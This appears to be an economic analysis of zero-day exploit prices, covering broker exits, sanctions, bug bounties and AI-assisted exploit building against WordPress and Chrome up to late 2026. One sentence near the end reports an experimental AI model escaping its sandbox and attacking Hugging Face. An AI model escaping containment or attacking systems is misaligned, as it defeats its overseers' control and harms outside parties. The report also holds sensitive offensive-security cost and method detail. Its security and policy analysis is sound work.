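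Trade restrictions usually reduce demand. In 2021 the United States put COSEINC, a Singaporean exploit company, on a list that restricts American exports to it, probably because it had sold exploits to the Chinese government. In 2023 President Biden ordered agencies not to use commercial spyware that threatens American security or that foreign governments are likely to misuse. A spyware vendor that loses customers has less to spend on exploits, though an American agency can still buy exploits and build its own tools.

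### Brokers that leave

Public price lists exist only because a few brokers find them useful. When Zerodium published the first one in 2015, its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, joked that the first rule of the business was to "never discuss prices publicly", Security Affairs reported. Most buyers still don't publish their prices, and those that do can stop at any time.

Zerodium stopped operating publicly in January 2025, when it replaced its website with a single page containing an encryption key. The newsletter Intelligence Online had reported in May 2024 that the company was absent from the market. Its reasons remain unclear. It might have run short of customers, lost researchers to Crowdfense's higher offers or decided to work privately. If it was working privately, exploits were still being sold at prices outsiders could not see.

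A better-documented exit came in 2015, when Netragard closed its exploit acquisition program, though it had no public price list to withdraw. Netragard had supplied Hacking Team, whose leaked customer list included governments with poor human rights records. In *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down*, Netragard said the leak had proved that it couldn't check buyers' ethics and intentions well enough, and it also cited politics and its main line of business. Researchers therefore lost a buyer for reasons unrelated to how hard exploits were to write.

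On 24 February 2026, the United States sanctioned Operation Zero and Advance Security Solutions. TechCrunch's *Treasury sanctions Russian zero-day broker accused of buying exploits* (2026) reported that the sanctions also covered the two companies' founders and associates, and Komersant Ukrainian's *Washington slaps sanctions on Russian hackers* lists Special Technology Services, a firm in the United Arab Emirates. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* reports that the government combined its usual cyber sanctions with a previously unenforced law against stealing American trade secrets.

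Sanctions make it legally dangerous for Americans to deal with these brokers, and riskier for anyone who uses American banks. A foreign researcher would want a higher price to accept that risk, or would sell elsewhere, so a sanctioned broker might have to raise its offers even if exploits were getting cheaper. Operation Zero cut its prices six months before the sanctions, so the sanctions can't have caused the cut.

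### Brokers that arrive

New brokers tend to push posted prices up. Researchers want a broker they can trust, and a newcomer has no record of paying on time or keeping secrets, so posting high prices is the quickest way to get their attention.

Several brokers have started up in the Gulf. Crowdfense, in the Emirates, tripled its announced budget between 2018 and 2024, and the start-up that offered $20 million for phone attacks in August 2025 was also based there. The Emirati government was paying an American supplier for a zero-click phone exploit as early as 2016, so the region had demand before it had brokers of its own. Public sources don't show whether that demand has grown since then or now goes through local companies instead.

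IRIS C2 shows how little a company needs for its prices to enter the record. Krebs on Security traced it to Calvexa Group, a Virginia company registered as a federal contractor that doesn't appear to hold any direct government contracts. Its address belongs to the lobbyist Jack Burkman. He and Jacob Wohl, the company's public face, pleaded guilty to the same fraud charge in 2022. Wohl said that Burkman had no part in running the business day to day and that it had about 40 employees, none of whom could list the job on LinkedIn.

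Wohl also said that researchers often bring the company unfinished work, such as a flaw in a phone's media software without a stable exploit, and that its staff complete it. If true, this would fit a market in which flaws had become easier to find than to exploit. But Wohl's record makes him an unreliable source, and nobody has shown that IRIS C2 has bought anything.

### An average that moves by itself

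These arrivals and departures would distort any index of brokers' prices. The table shows the average top price for an iPhone attack across brokers with a known offer, and excludes sanctioned companies from February 2026 onward.

| Date | Brokers and top iPhone prices | Average | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Zerodium $2M, Crowdfense $7M, Operation Zero $20M | $9.7M | – |
| January 2025 | Crowdfense $7M, Operation Zero $20M | $13.5M | Zerodium took down its website |
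| August 2025 | Crowdfense $7M, Operation Zero $2.5M, Advanced Security Solutions $20M | $9.8M | Operation Zero cut its price and a start-up appeared |
| February 2026 | Crowdfense $7M | $7M | The United States sanctioned two brokers |
| July 2026 | Crowdfense $7M, IRIS C2 $7M | $7M | IRIS C2's offer became widely known |

Only one broker changed its price, and that price was probably an advertisement. This alone makes the average rise by 40% in one month and then fall by almost half in just over a year. Somebody looking for signs of AI might mistake this for a market that peaked in early 2025 and fell as models improved. The median would be a little better, but it would also jump in January 2025, from $7 million to $13.5 million.

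Following a single broker avoids this problem, but a broker can also change the categories on its list. According to Security Affairs, Crowdfense's 2024 programme added business software and the parts of a phone that handle wireless signals, so its overall range of payouts is hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Explaining the rise from 2019 to 2024

General inflation of about 4% a year would have raised Crowdfense's 2019 price for a zero-click iPhone chain from $3 million to $3.65 million, so it explains about $0.65 million of the $4 million increase.

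Crowdfense's price for an iPhone attack through Safari rose by 40% in total, while its price for a zero-click chain rose by 133%. The two attacks start differently but then have to get through many of the same inner defences. If those defences had caused the whole rise in the zero-click price, the two prices should have grown at similar rates.

| Part of the increase | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
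| General inflation | $0.65M | 16% |
| Further growth that the Safari price shared | $0.55M | 14% |
| Growth in the zero-click price alone | $2.8M | 70% |

The split is rough because it assumes that posted prices match what brokers actually paid, and because Safari exploits may have been unusually cheap after the glut of 2020. But it suggests that most of the rise came from something specific to attacks that need no click.

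Stronger defences may explain some of the price rises. Apple put a sandbox around incoming iMessages in 2020, which made a common zero-click route harder to use, and Lockdown Mode later closed other routes for people who turned it on. Government demand may also have raised prices. Governments had wanted access to encrypted messaging apps since at least 2017, and Crowdfense's price for a zero-click attack through such an app rose even faster than its iPhone price. Crowdfense's budget also doubled while Zerodium's prices stood still, so it may have been trying to attract researchers from rivals.

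Google strengthened Chrome during the same years, including a 2022 change that made one of the most common memory errors harder to exploit, yet Crowdfense's price for attacking Chrome on a desktop computer stayed at $1.5 million. Better defences don't seem to raise prices when buyers aren't competing harder for access. Strong demand doesn't seem to be enough either, since Zerodium stopped buying Safari exploits during the 2020 glut of iPhone exploits even though governments still wanted to get into iPhones. The largest increases probably needed both better defences and stronger demand, in which case any split of the $2.8 million between the two would be arbitrary.

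Zerodium complicates even that explanation, because it faced the same phone defences and sold to some of the same kinds of customers, but kept its top iPhone price at $2 million until it closed. If the market had moved to $7 million, Zerodium should have struggled to buy exploits, which would fit its disappearance. If the market hadn't moved that far, Crowdfense's increase was partly advertising. A few sale prices for phone exploit chains from those years would show which happened, but none is public.

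Platform defences could account for anything from very little of the price rise to about five-sixths of it, which is all of it except inflation. The same range applies to demand and to Crowdfense's wish to attract sellers. Growth specific to zero-click attacks raised their price by two-thirds over five years. If AI had cut the price of those attacks by 40% over the same period, it would have offset that growth, and Crowdfense's zero-click price would have risen no faster than its Safari price.

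## What AI changed in 2025 and 2026, and what prices did

By late 2026 researchers had used AI to find or build much of what exploit brokers buy, from single flaws in web software to a complete attack on Chrome. Their published costs range from about $4 to $40,000, and each figure covers a different amount of work.

### Web software

The cheapest zero-days came from WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for widely used website software. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes a system that researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security built in three days. AI agents read a plugin's code, set up a working copy and tried the suspected attack in a browser. In 72 hours they found more than 300 critical zero-days, at an average AI cost of about $20 each.

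People still had to spend 30 to 60 minutes checking each flaw. At the salary in the RAND study, $210,000 a year including overheads, that is about $50 to $105 of labour, so checking a flaw cost more than finding it. Steven Yu, one of the researchers, warned against applying the $20 figure to other software. WordPress has more than a million plugins, and many have a single volunteer maintainer and no security budget.

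In May 2026 Google's analysts also described the first criminal zero-day exploit that they linked to AI help. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, it targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page, and let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. Google alerted the tool's maker before the group could begin its planned mass attacks. Because it requires a password, the exploit would probably interest few of a broker's customers, and the group apparently made it without a broker's help.

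A much more valuable WordPress exploit followed in July. Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, gave the source code of WordPress itself to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available OpenAI model. He adapted his prompt from one OpenAI had used to solve a well-known mathematics problem. According to Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), the model ran up to four agents at a time and was told to work for at least six hours. It found a flaw that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Kues then asked whether an attacker could use the flaw to take over the whole site, and about four hours later the model found a way.

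Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls the wp2shell exploit the first of its kind in WordPress core in nearly a decade. WordPress released a fix on 17 July.

Kues put the cost at about $25 because the work used half of one week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. OpenAI might charge much more for the same use if it were billed by the token. Kues also spent the next day working out what the model had done and writing a report. At RAND's salary figure, that day would cost about $840, more than 30 times the AI bill.

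### Flaws and exploits in browsers and operating systems

Brokers pay more for attacks on browsers, which are far better defended than plugins. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a test of seven public models on one critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best of the earlier models ran for 25 hours, cost $350 and didn't find it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

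A tenfold fall in two months is large, but Xint sells AI-powered flaw discovery and tested only one flaw. It also had to know about that flaw to score the models. A researcher looking for a new flaw has to pay for searches where there is nothing to find.

N-day exploits have become cheap as well. For *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026), Anyday Security gave the public advisory and patch for each of several hundred fixed flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux to GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download and run. The model produced at least a repeatable crash for more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. For 80% of the working exploits, Anyday found no public exploit that the model could have copied.

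Causing a crash is relatively easy, but Anyday describes one case in which the system did more. For $48.65, it turned a Linux kernel flaw into a way for an ordinary user to take control of the machine. Anyday offers the exploits to verified defenders, but doesn't report exactly how many flaws the system tried, so the success rate is unknown.

The number of flaws that Anthropic's models found in Firefox grew quickly. Pesoli and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla later credited the more capable Mythos Preview with 271 of the flaws it fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity. Mozilla's engineers had built a system around the model that ran tests in parallel, removed duplicates and fed the results into the normal bug-fixing process.

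AI made slower progress at writing exploits. When Anthropic tried to get Claude to exploit the Firefox flaws, Claude wrote one working exploit, but only for a test version of the browser without some of its usual defences. It could not yet combine several flaws to escape the browser.

*I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, from the security company Hacktron, describes how the company's Mohan Pedhapati used AI to build an attack on the outdated version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. The attack used flaws that were already known, though one had no public exploit. The work took a week, $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time, which would cost roughly another $2,100 at RAND's salary figure.

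Three months later, Pedhapati tried newer models. He reports in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took control of the part of a recent Chrome version that draws web pages, with only occasional nudges from him. Such an exploit is only the first stage of the exploit chains that brokers advertise for.

### Complete Chrome chains

Two companies published complete exploit chains in 2026. Calif, which later posted the iPhone jailbreak, combined five flaws to get from V8 to the process that handles graphics. According to Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the project took three months of part-time work and produced a reliable exploit in early June. Gemini, Claude and Codex did most of the work. Calif collected $117,000 in rewards from Google.

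The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes a chain of three zero-days that ran code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt built it between 2 and 7 August by directing agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched Chrome's code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit. People chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which flaws to combine. XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI, and Google paid XBOW $250,000, the most Google offers for a single Chrome report.

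The six days followed months of preparation. XBOW took on the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that before language models a team of four would have needed six to nine months. His company benefits from that comparison, but the estimate fits what people in the trade told DeSombre Bernsen in 2025.

The estimated four people working for six to nine months would cost roughly $420,000 to $630,000 at RAND's salary. XBOW's six-day run cost around 90% less, at about $45,000, including about $5,000 for Dolan-Gavitt's time. The true saving is smaller because the $45,000 leaves out everything XBOW learned and built beforehand.

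Google's $250,000 reward would not have covered the old team's labour. A researcher with such a chain had a strong reason to sell it to a broker, and Crowdfense was advertising up to $1.5 million. At XBOW's costs, reporting the chain to Google makes a good profit. AI may therefore have led researchers to report some chains to Google that they would otherwise have sold to brokers. If so, brokers' prices would reflect only part of the increase in supply.

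### Why a $4 flaw doesn't make a $13 chain

If finding a flaw in Chrome costs $4.24, finding three should cost about $13. XBOW spent roughly 3,000 times that on AI alone.

Failed searches explain part of the difference, but the flaws also had to fit together. XBOW's second flaw worked only because the first had given the attacker control of some of Chrome's memory, and the third depended on the second. Late in the work, XBOW learned that Google already knew about one of the flaws. The chain still worked because the team had built it from replaceable parts and had spares ready.

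None of the published AI costs include the months of support that a broker's customer expects as well.

The $25 spent on wp2shell also covers only one researcher's successful search. Even if 99 other people had each spent $25 searching WordPress and found nothing, the total would be $2,500, or 0.5% of the $500,000 in the title of Kues's account. That $500,000 is a plausible maximum, since Crowdfense was offering the same for attacks on common web servers. But Kues reported the flaw, so nobody found out what a broker would have paid.

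A careful buyer would have offered much less than $500,000, because anyone with a subscription could have run the same search. Under the formula for an exploit's value, v / (r + h), a buyer who would pay $500,000 for an exploit with an average life of one year should pay about $44,000 if the average life is one month. The $25 cost doesn't change either number, but it helps explain why a buyer might expect a short life.

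Some direct evidence suggests that people are finding the same flaws more often. Google's *Expanding Transparency* (2026) reports that the company now gets 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023. Total reports have risen too, so the chance that any one report is a duplicate has probably risen by much less. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that every team the company asked at the May hacking contest had used AI, often to look for flaws, though with many false alarms. Four teams attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and two of them used flaws that others had already shown at the contest.

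Google's own bug searches also shorten the lives of exploits. Two Chrome releases in mid-2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google's AI also found a way out of the sandbox that had been in the code for more than 13 years, about twice the average life of an exploit in the RAND data. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* describes separate AI agents that propose several fixes for each bug, pick the best one, and write the tests.

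### What brokers and criminals were asking

Brokers' top offers did not visibly fall in 2026, but this is weak evidence because of when the prices were checked. TrendAI checked Crowdfense's list in early April, three months before Kues's WordPress exploit and four months before XBOW's chain. The check shows that Crowdfense hadn't responded to the AI of early 2026, but not how brokers responded to models that write exploits.

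Bi.Zone reported more recently, in August, that prices on criminal forums were steady, and CNews published the price ranges. Exploits for known flaws in WordPress plugins and similar web software cost $500 to $10,000. Zero-days for corporate equipment, or for taking control of a computer, started at $50,000 and could exceed $100,000. Crowdfense posts similar prices for most routers and firewalls, so the forum figures are at least believable.

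Bi.Zone's explanation, that AI tools couldn't yet write a finished exploit, was out of date by then. A public model had produced the wp2shell exploit in July, and XBOW built its Chrome chain in early August. Criminals may have been slower to use the tools, or the AI companies' safeguards may have stopped them. Demand may also have grown with supply. Bi.Zone found that the share of targeted attacks that exploited a vulnerability rose from 7% in 2025 to 9% in 2026.

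The price data also have problems. CNews gives no ranges for 2025, so readers have to rely on Bi.Zone's claim that prices held level. The figures are asking prices, and the forums are losing sellers, with exploit sales falling from 18% of adverts in 2025 to 13% in 2026. In a later study of zero-day adverts, Bi.Zone found one that closed within a day and another in under six hours. If cheaper exploits sell fastest, analysts will tend to collect adverts for the expensive ones, and average prices could look steady while actual prices fell.

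That later study also tests how long zero-days last. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that Bi.Zone tried to match adverts from January to October 2026 with flaws that had since become public. It could attempt a match for 70% of the adverts, and 77% of those still had no public description by November. Nearly half of the unmatched adverts dated from the first half of the year.

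If sellers posted adverts at a steady rate, about 60% of the zero-days on sale in the first half were still unknown to the public at least four months later. If their average life were three months, the hypothetical figure used earlier for d'Antoine's half-day, at most 26% would have lasted that long. So the forum zero-days don't seem to become public that fast.

But the 60% is probably too high. Some of the exploits may never have existed, in which case there was no flaw to describe publicly. Bi.Zone did not independently confirm the sellers' claims (Antipov, 2026, *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*). Software makers also fix some flaws without describing them. The mix of products is also very different from a phone broker's. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the adverts, WordPress for 15% (nearly all of it for plugins), and macOS for 2%.

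### Bug bounties moved first

Google changed its rewards twice in 2026 and gave AI as a reason. In the spring it cut the base reward for a memory flaw in Chrome to $500. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported that researchers had noticed some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former size. Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026) reported that Google also dropped its bonuses for exploits that take over the part of Chrome that draws web pages, because AI had made such finds "almost routine". GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra wrote this kind of exploit for Pedhapati a few months later.

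In the same update, Google raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, for a zero-click attack on a Pixel phone that gets into its security chip and survives a restart. The reward for the same attack without surviving a restart rose from $500,000 to $750,000. Google said it was giving priority to flaws that AI tools find harder to detect, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* (2026). Google had responded to AI by cutting some prices by up to 90% and raising others by 50%.

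On 13 October Google partly reversed the Chrome cut. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) reports a new base of $2,000 and up to $20,000 for the most serious memory flaws and for sandbox escapes. A reward that had fallen to a tenth of its old value would be back to about 40% of that value if it also quadrupled. Google applied the new rates to reports still waiting since the end of April, which suggests it thought the spring rates were too low. Google said it wanted to reward more kinds of deep security research.

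Google kept the $250,000 reward for a full Chrome chain. Its April rules limited these bonuses to four, and it had awarded all four by 16 October, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026). XBOW's was presumably one of them. Google had not said when it would offer more.

Google's posted bonus never changed, but it has effectively fallen to zero for a researcher with a fifth chain, who now has more reason to approach a broker. Zerodium's pause on iPhone exploits in 2020 was similar, except that Google set its limit in advance, perhaps to control its budget.

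Total spending has risen, while rewards for easy flaws have fallen. Google paid $11.8 million to 660 researchers in 2024 and $17.1 million to 747 in 2025, so the average payment per researcher rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. When Google announced the spring cuts, it expected to pay more in total in 2026, but it hasn't published that total. Paying more in total at lower prices per flaw would mean buying many more flaws, as would be expected if AI had made them cheaper to find.

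Apple responded by capping how many open reports each researcher can have. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports the cap, citing the Financial Times, whereas D'Antoine had described the programme as paused. Amateurs using AI had been sending in large numbers of poor reports, some about flaws that didn't exist. The top reward stayed at $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses.

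The cap also delayed good reports. Bynario, the start-up where Pesoli works, sent Apple eight reports in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in Apple's Mac software in three weeks, and reached the cap after reporting five. Sims reports in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that researchers who reach the cap must wait 30 days unless Apple raises their limit, and that one of Bynario's exploits could have been worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Others may find the same flaw during that wait, so limits like Apple's could push some researchers towards brokers.

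### Two opposite conclusions from the same prices

Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE argues that high broker prices prove that vulnerability discovery is not becoming a commodity. He says that serious exploits sold for tens of thousands of dollars a decade ago, while the top offer was $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million "today". Fuzzing and then AI made it easier to find flaws throughout that period. He argues that if discovery had become a commodity, the extra supply should have pushed prices down.

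His numbers are real, but they can't be compared over time. The early figure is for sales of ordinary exploits, while the later ones are the highest posted offers from different brokers for different kinds of attack. The newest date from 2024. All of them predate models that could write a browser exploit, so they can't show how the market reacted to such models. Even a current $7 million offer would be for a complete, working exploit chain, so the price could stay high if discovery became nearly free but the rest of the work stayed scarce.

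AISLE also sells AI-driven discovery, so Vlcek has an interest in showing that good discovery is still valuable. But part of his argument doesn't depend on the price series. He says that different analysis tools often find almost entirely different flaws in the same code. If so, a researcher with an unusual tool could still find flaws that nobody else has, however many people query the public models. Google's growing pile of duplicates is consistent with this, because most of the duplicates are probably flaws that everyone's tools find.

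Vlcek and the people who see a collapse agree that shallow discovery and exploits for known flaws have lost most of their value, so they disagree mainly about the expensive end of the market.

Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026), a security company's newsletter, illustrates the collapse argument by saying that the price of attacking "just fell through the floor". Kues's bill fell, but no one has reported what happened to the price. Pixee's point about incentives is better. If the next AI search will find the same flaw anyway, a researcher gains little by keeping it secret and waiting for a broker. This argument depends on how long exploits last, and it would hold even if wp2shell had cost $25,000 to find.

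Vlcek uses an old price to infer how hard discovery is now, and Pixee uses a new discovery cost to infer a price. Both mistakenly do this without a price and a cost for the same product in the same year.

### What happened to each kind of target

The table compares the best cost figure for each kind of target with the nearest price. The Chrome chain's cost includes labour, while the others cover only AI use.

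| Target | Cost with AI | Price evidence | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress plugins | About $20 a flaw | $500–$10,000 on criminal forums for known web flaws, reportedly steady | Much cheaper to find, with no fall in price visible |
| Patched flaws in browsers and operating systems | Median $25.42 to reach at least a crash | No price series | Value has probably fallen |
| WordPress core and web servers | About $25 for one exploit | Up to $500,000 for web servers, the same as in 2019 | One cheap success, price unknown |
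| Single Chrome flaws | $4.24 for a flaw Xint already knew about | Google's base reward was $500 in spring and $2,000 in October | Price has fallen |
| Complete desktop Chrome chains | About $45,000 after months of preparation | Google's $250,000 unchanged but limited to four, Crowdfense's $1.5M unchanged since 2019 | Cost has fallen sharply, and buyers may soon have too many |
| Zero-click phone chains | No public figure | Crowdfense's $7M unchanged since 2024, Google's top Pixel reward up 50% | No sign of a fall |

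The evidence is strongest for single Chrome flaws, where the same buyer, Google, lowered its price for the same product and said why. But that price is a bounty, and Google has to read every report it receives, so the many AI reports cost it money that a broker with a few trusted suppliers doesn't have to spend. Google may have made part of the spring cut to get fewer reports.

Prices for n-day exploits, which target patched flaws, could fall if AI makes them less scarce. A company such as Exodus could charge for these exploits because few people could write them quickly from a patch. If a free model can do much of that work for about $25, customers have less reason to buy. Reliable n-day exploits for phones may still be hard to make, and Anyday didn't test any.

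There is good public evidence that the supply of complete Chrome chains has grown, but poor evidence on their price. XBOW and Calif both reported chains, and Google used up its four bonuses in less than six months. No broker is known to have changed its Chrome offer. Crowdfense may still be paying up to $1.5 million, or it may have been turning sellers away since the summer.

The only recent price change for phone exploits is an increase in Google's Pixel reward. Google may have raised it because such attacks are still scarce, or because it fears them more now that AI can help attackers. Either reason would be consistent with AI not having made phone exploits cheap by May 2026. The increase is little evidence about the months since, when public models became able to do the hardest parts of a browser exploit.

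## Whether prices would move early enough, and what to watch with them

If public AI models made phone exploits cheaper in the second half of 2026, brokers' price lists might not show it right away. Researchers first need access to a capable model and time to build exploits with it. A broker then has to test and buy those exploits, receive enough similar ones to become choosy, and decide to publish a lower price.

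### From a new model to a new price list

Known cases give a rough length for each step.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers get the model | None | 3 months | OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. Mythos Preview was finding Firefox flaws by April 2026, but outsiders first built whole exploits with public models around July |
| They build an exploit chain | 1 week | 3 months | XBOW's six days, after long preparation, and Calif's three months part-time |
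| A broker tests and buys it | 1 week | 1 month | Zerodium's promise to sellers. The slow figure is a guess |
| The broker has enough of them | 3 months | 6 months | Google awarded four bonuses for full Chrome chains in under six months, so two would take about three |
| The broker publishes a lower price | 2 months | 27 months | Zerodium's delay in 2020, and the average wait for a new Crowdfense list |
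| Total | About 5.5 months | About 40 months | |

The last step matters most because brokers rarely revise their lists. Between 2015 and 2019, Zerodium's revisions came 10, 11, 17 and 8 months apart. Crowdfense's three known lists were published 11 and about 61 months apart.

If a glut starts at a random moment, the average wait for the next price revision is the sum of the squared gaps between revisions, divided by twice the sum of the gaps. This is longer than half the average gap because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The wait is 574 / 92, or about 6 months, for Zerodium and 3,842 / 144, or about 27 months, for Crowdfense. Crowdfense may have published lists that nobody recorded, which would shorten its wait. A broker with too many exploits also has a reason to revise its list sooner, though it can pay less without telling anyone.

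AI models improve much faster than that. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for Firefox flaws in a test where Anthropic's previous best model wrote two. The two models' results were published about two months apart. In Xint's test, the cost of finding one Chrome flaw fell tenfold between July and September. If a new generation arrives every two or three months, the quick case spans about two generations and the slow case at least 13. A price cut published in December 2026 would at best reflect the models of early summer.

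Prices could still be useful if they moved before the attacks became public. The DarkSword chain probably existed for about half a year before Google described it. In the quick case, a broker would publish a lower price about five months after the first sales, which would give a month's warning. In the slow case, the lower price would come more than two years too late to give any warning.

Brokers might also act before any glut, because they read the same news as everyone else. Google cut its Chrome rewards in spring 2026, before outsiders used public models to build full exploit chains that summer. A broker that expected exploits to stop working sooner could ask sellers for longer warranties the same week without changing its price list.

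### Exploits that never reach a broker

Some of the attackers best placed to use AI don't need brokers, and the exploits they build themselves have no price. DeSombre Bernsen reports that most of the American intelligence community experiments with AI in-house. One publicly known programme, INGOTS, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to automate the creation and modification of exploit chains.

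Other governments also develop their own exploits. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* found no documented purchase by Iran or North Korea, and reports that Microsoft and Google attributed a Chrome zero-day used by North Korean hackers in 2024 to North Korea's own developers. China puts public prices on some exploits through the prizes at its Tianfu Cup hacking contest, but the prize pool fell 93%, from $1.88 million in 2021 to about $140,000 in 2026. By then the police ministry was running the contest in greater secrecy. The fall had nothing to do with AI, so treating the prizes as market prices would be misleading.

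Stolen source code could help such programmes. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days used in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes Chinese-linked spies who broke into technology companies and took intellectual property, possibly including source code, which they could search for new flaws. A capable model should make that search easier, since Adam Kues's $25 WordPress search also started from source code, although his was public. Hackers of this kind were already using AI in 2025. TrendAI found heavy use of AI services for translating code between programming languages in the leaked contents of one hacker's workstation, which probably belonged to someone aligned with China.

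AI companies also keep their strongest models away from the market. At the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May, none of the contestants Trend Micro's researcher spoke to reported using Mythos. Anthropic later released it to the public as Fable 5, with restrictions that the researcher thought left it of little use for security research. Meanwhile, Mozilla had been fixing the flaws Mythos found. So for a while, the most capable model was probably reducing brokers' supply of Firefox exploits, and a rise in their price would have been a sign of AI progress.

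Restrictions matter less as openly available models improve. Geenens (2026) argues in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* that models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 can reproduce advanced results when paired with good supporting software. Geenens also describes an attack that involved no exploit sale, in which an experimental OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

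Spyware companies both buy exploits and write them. Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to these companies in 2025 than to traditional government espionage groups, for the first time since Google began counting. If the companies' own researchers use AI to produce more exploits, the companies will buy fewer from brokers. Posted prices might then fall, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was AI or a drop in demand for spyware.

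### Phone prices and a company guarding its models

The best-known broker prices are for attacks on phones. An AI company protecting its models from theft has to worry about phones too, since an engineer's phone may hold private messages and login codes. But the models are on servers, and an intruder has cheaper ways to reach them than attacking a phone.

Remote-access appliances, which let staff connect to an office network from outside, are an obvious category to watch. Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for an attack on a Cisco or Fortinet product, one-seventieth of its top iPhone price. At its posted prices, an intruder could buy a firewall exploit for $100,000, another for $100,000 to take full control of a Windows machine, and a third for $500,000 to break out of a virtual machine onto the server running it. The total is $700,000, a tenth of the price of one iPhone chain. The three exploits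 might not work together, but if they did, the iPhone price could double or halve without changing the cost of this route.

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, of which 43 (48%) were in products made for organisations. Security and networking products accounted for 21, phones for 15, and browsers for less than a tenth of the total. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups targeted security appliances and devices on the edge of a network. Most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that would detect an intruder, so the true number of exploited zero-days is probably higher.

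Attackers can use a single Ivanti Connect Secure device to reach the rest of a network. TrendAI counts four major campaigns in 18 months against this remote-access product, which has about 33,000 installations. The product connects directly to an organisation's directory of user accounts. One group stole the login that an appliance used for that directory, then gained control of the whole network. Attackers also copied session cookies, which let them into internal applications without passing the second login check.

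Vlcek makes a similar point about the price lists he otherwise relies on, saying that the worst flaw for a typical company is in a remote-access appliance, a file-transfer tool or an email gateway. TrendAI thinks state hackers like these flaws because the flaws are cheap enough to use up.

An AI company also runs software that few other organisations do. According to TrendAI, contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin broke into LiteLLM, which passes requests to AI models; Nvidia's Megatron Bridge, which converts models between formats; and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. TrendAI's copy of Crowdfense's list has no price for any of these. Contestants also took over Microsoft's Exchange mail server, SharePoint document server and Edge browser, which are ordinary office software.

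Many intruders don't need a new exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, misusing credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. The 20% includes known vulnerabilities that victims hadn't patched. AI could make phishing much cheaper without affecting broker prices.

For such a company, the useful prices are those for appliances, office servers and desktop browsers, and most of these have barely moved since 2019 or have no history. The iPhone price mostly reflects how hard it is to hack one careful person's phone.

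### Other measures to watch

Several public measures cover more targets than the price lists do, and some are quicker.

Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If detected zero-days arrived independently at a steady rate, chance alone would typically move a yearly count of this size by about 9 in either direction, so the rise from 78 to 90 could easily be chance. The average of 11 a month reported for 2026 comes to 88 over eight months, compared with 60 at the 2025 rate, and chance would not usually produce a gap that large.

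Some of the rise might still come from how Google counts. Zero-days in phones rose from 9 to 15 in 2025, partly because investigators recovered more complete exploit chains and partly because attackers needed more flaws per chain. Better phone defences can therefore raise the count. Browser zero-days fell, but Charrier and colleagues think attackers may also have become better at hiding them.

**Zero Day Clock** is a website that tracks the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. According to its *Methodology*, the median time fell from 771 days for flaws with 2018 identifiers to zero for those from 2025. The share attacked on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%, and to 68% for the first months of 2026. Geenens reports that the share passed 80% in July and that the mean time had fallen to minus 8 hours.

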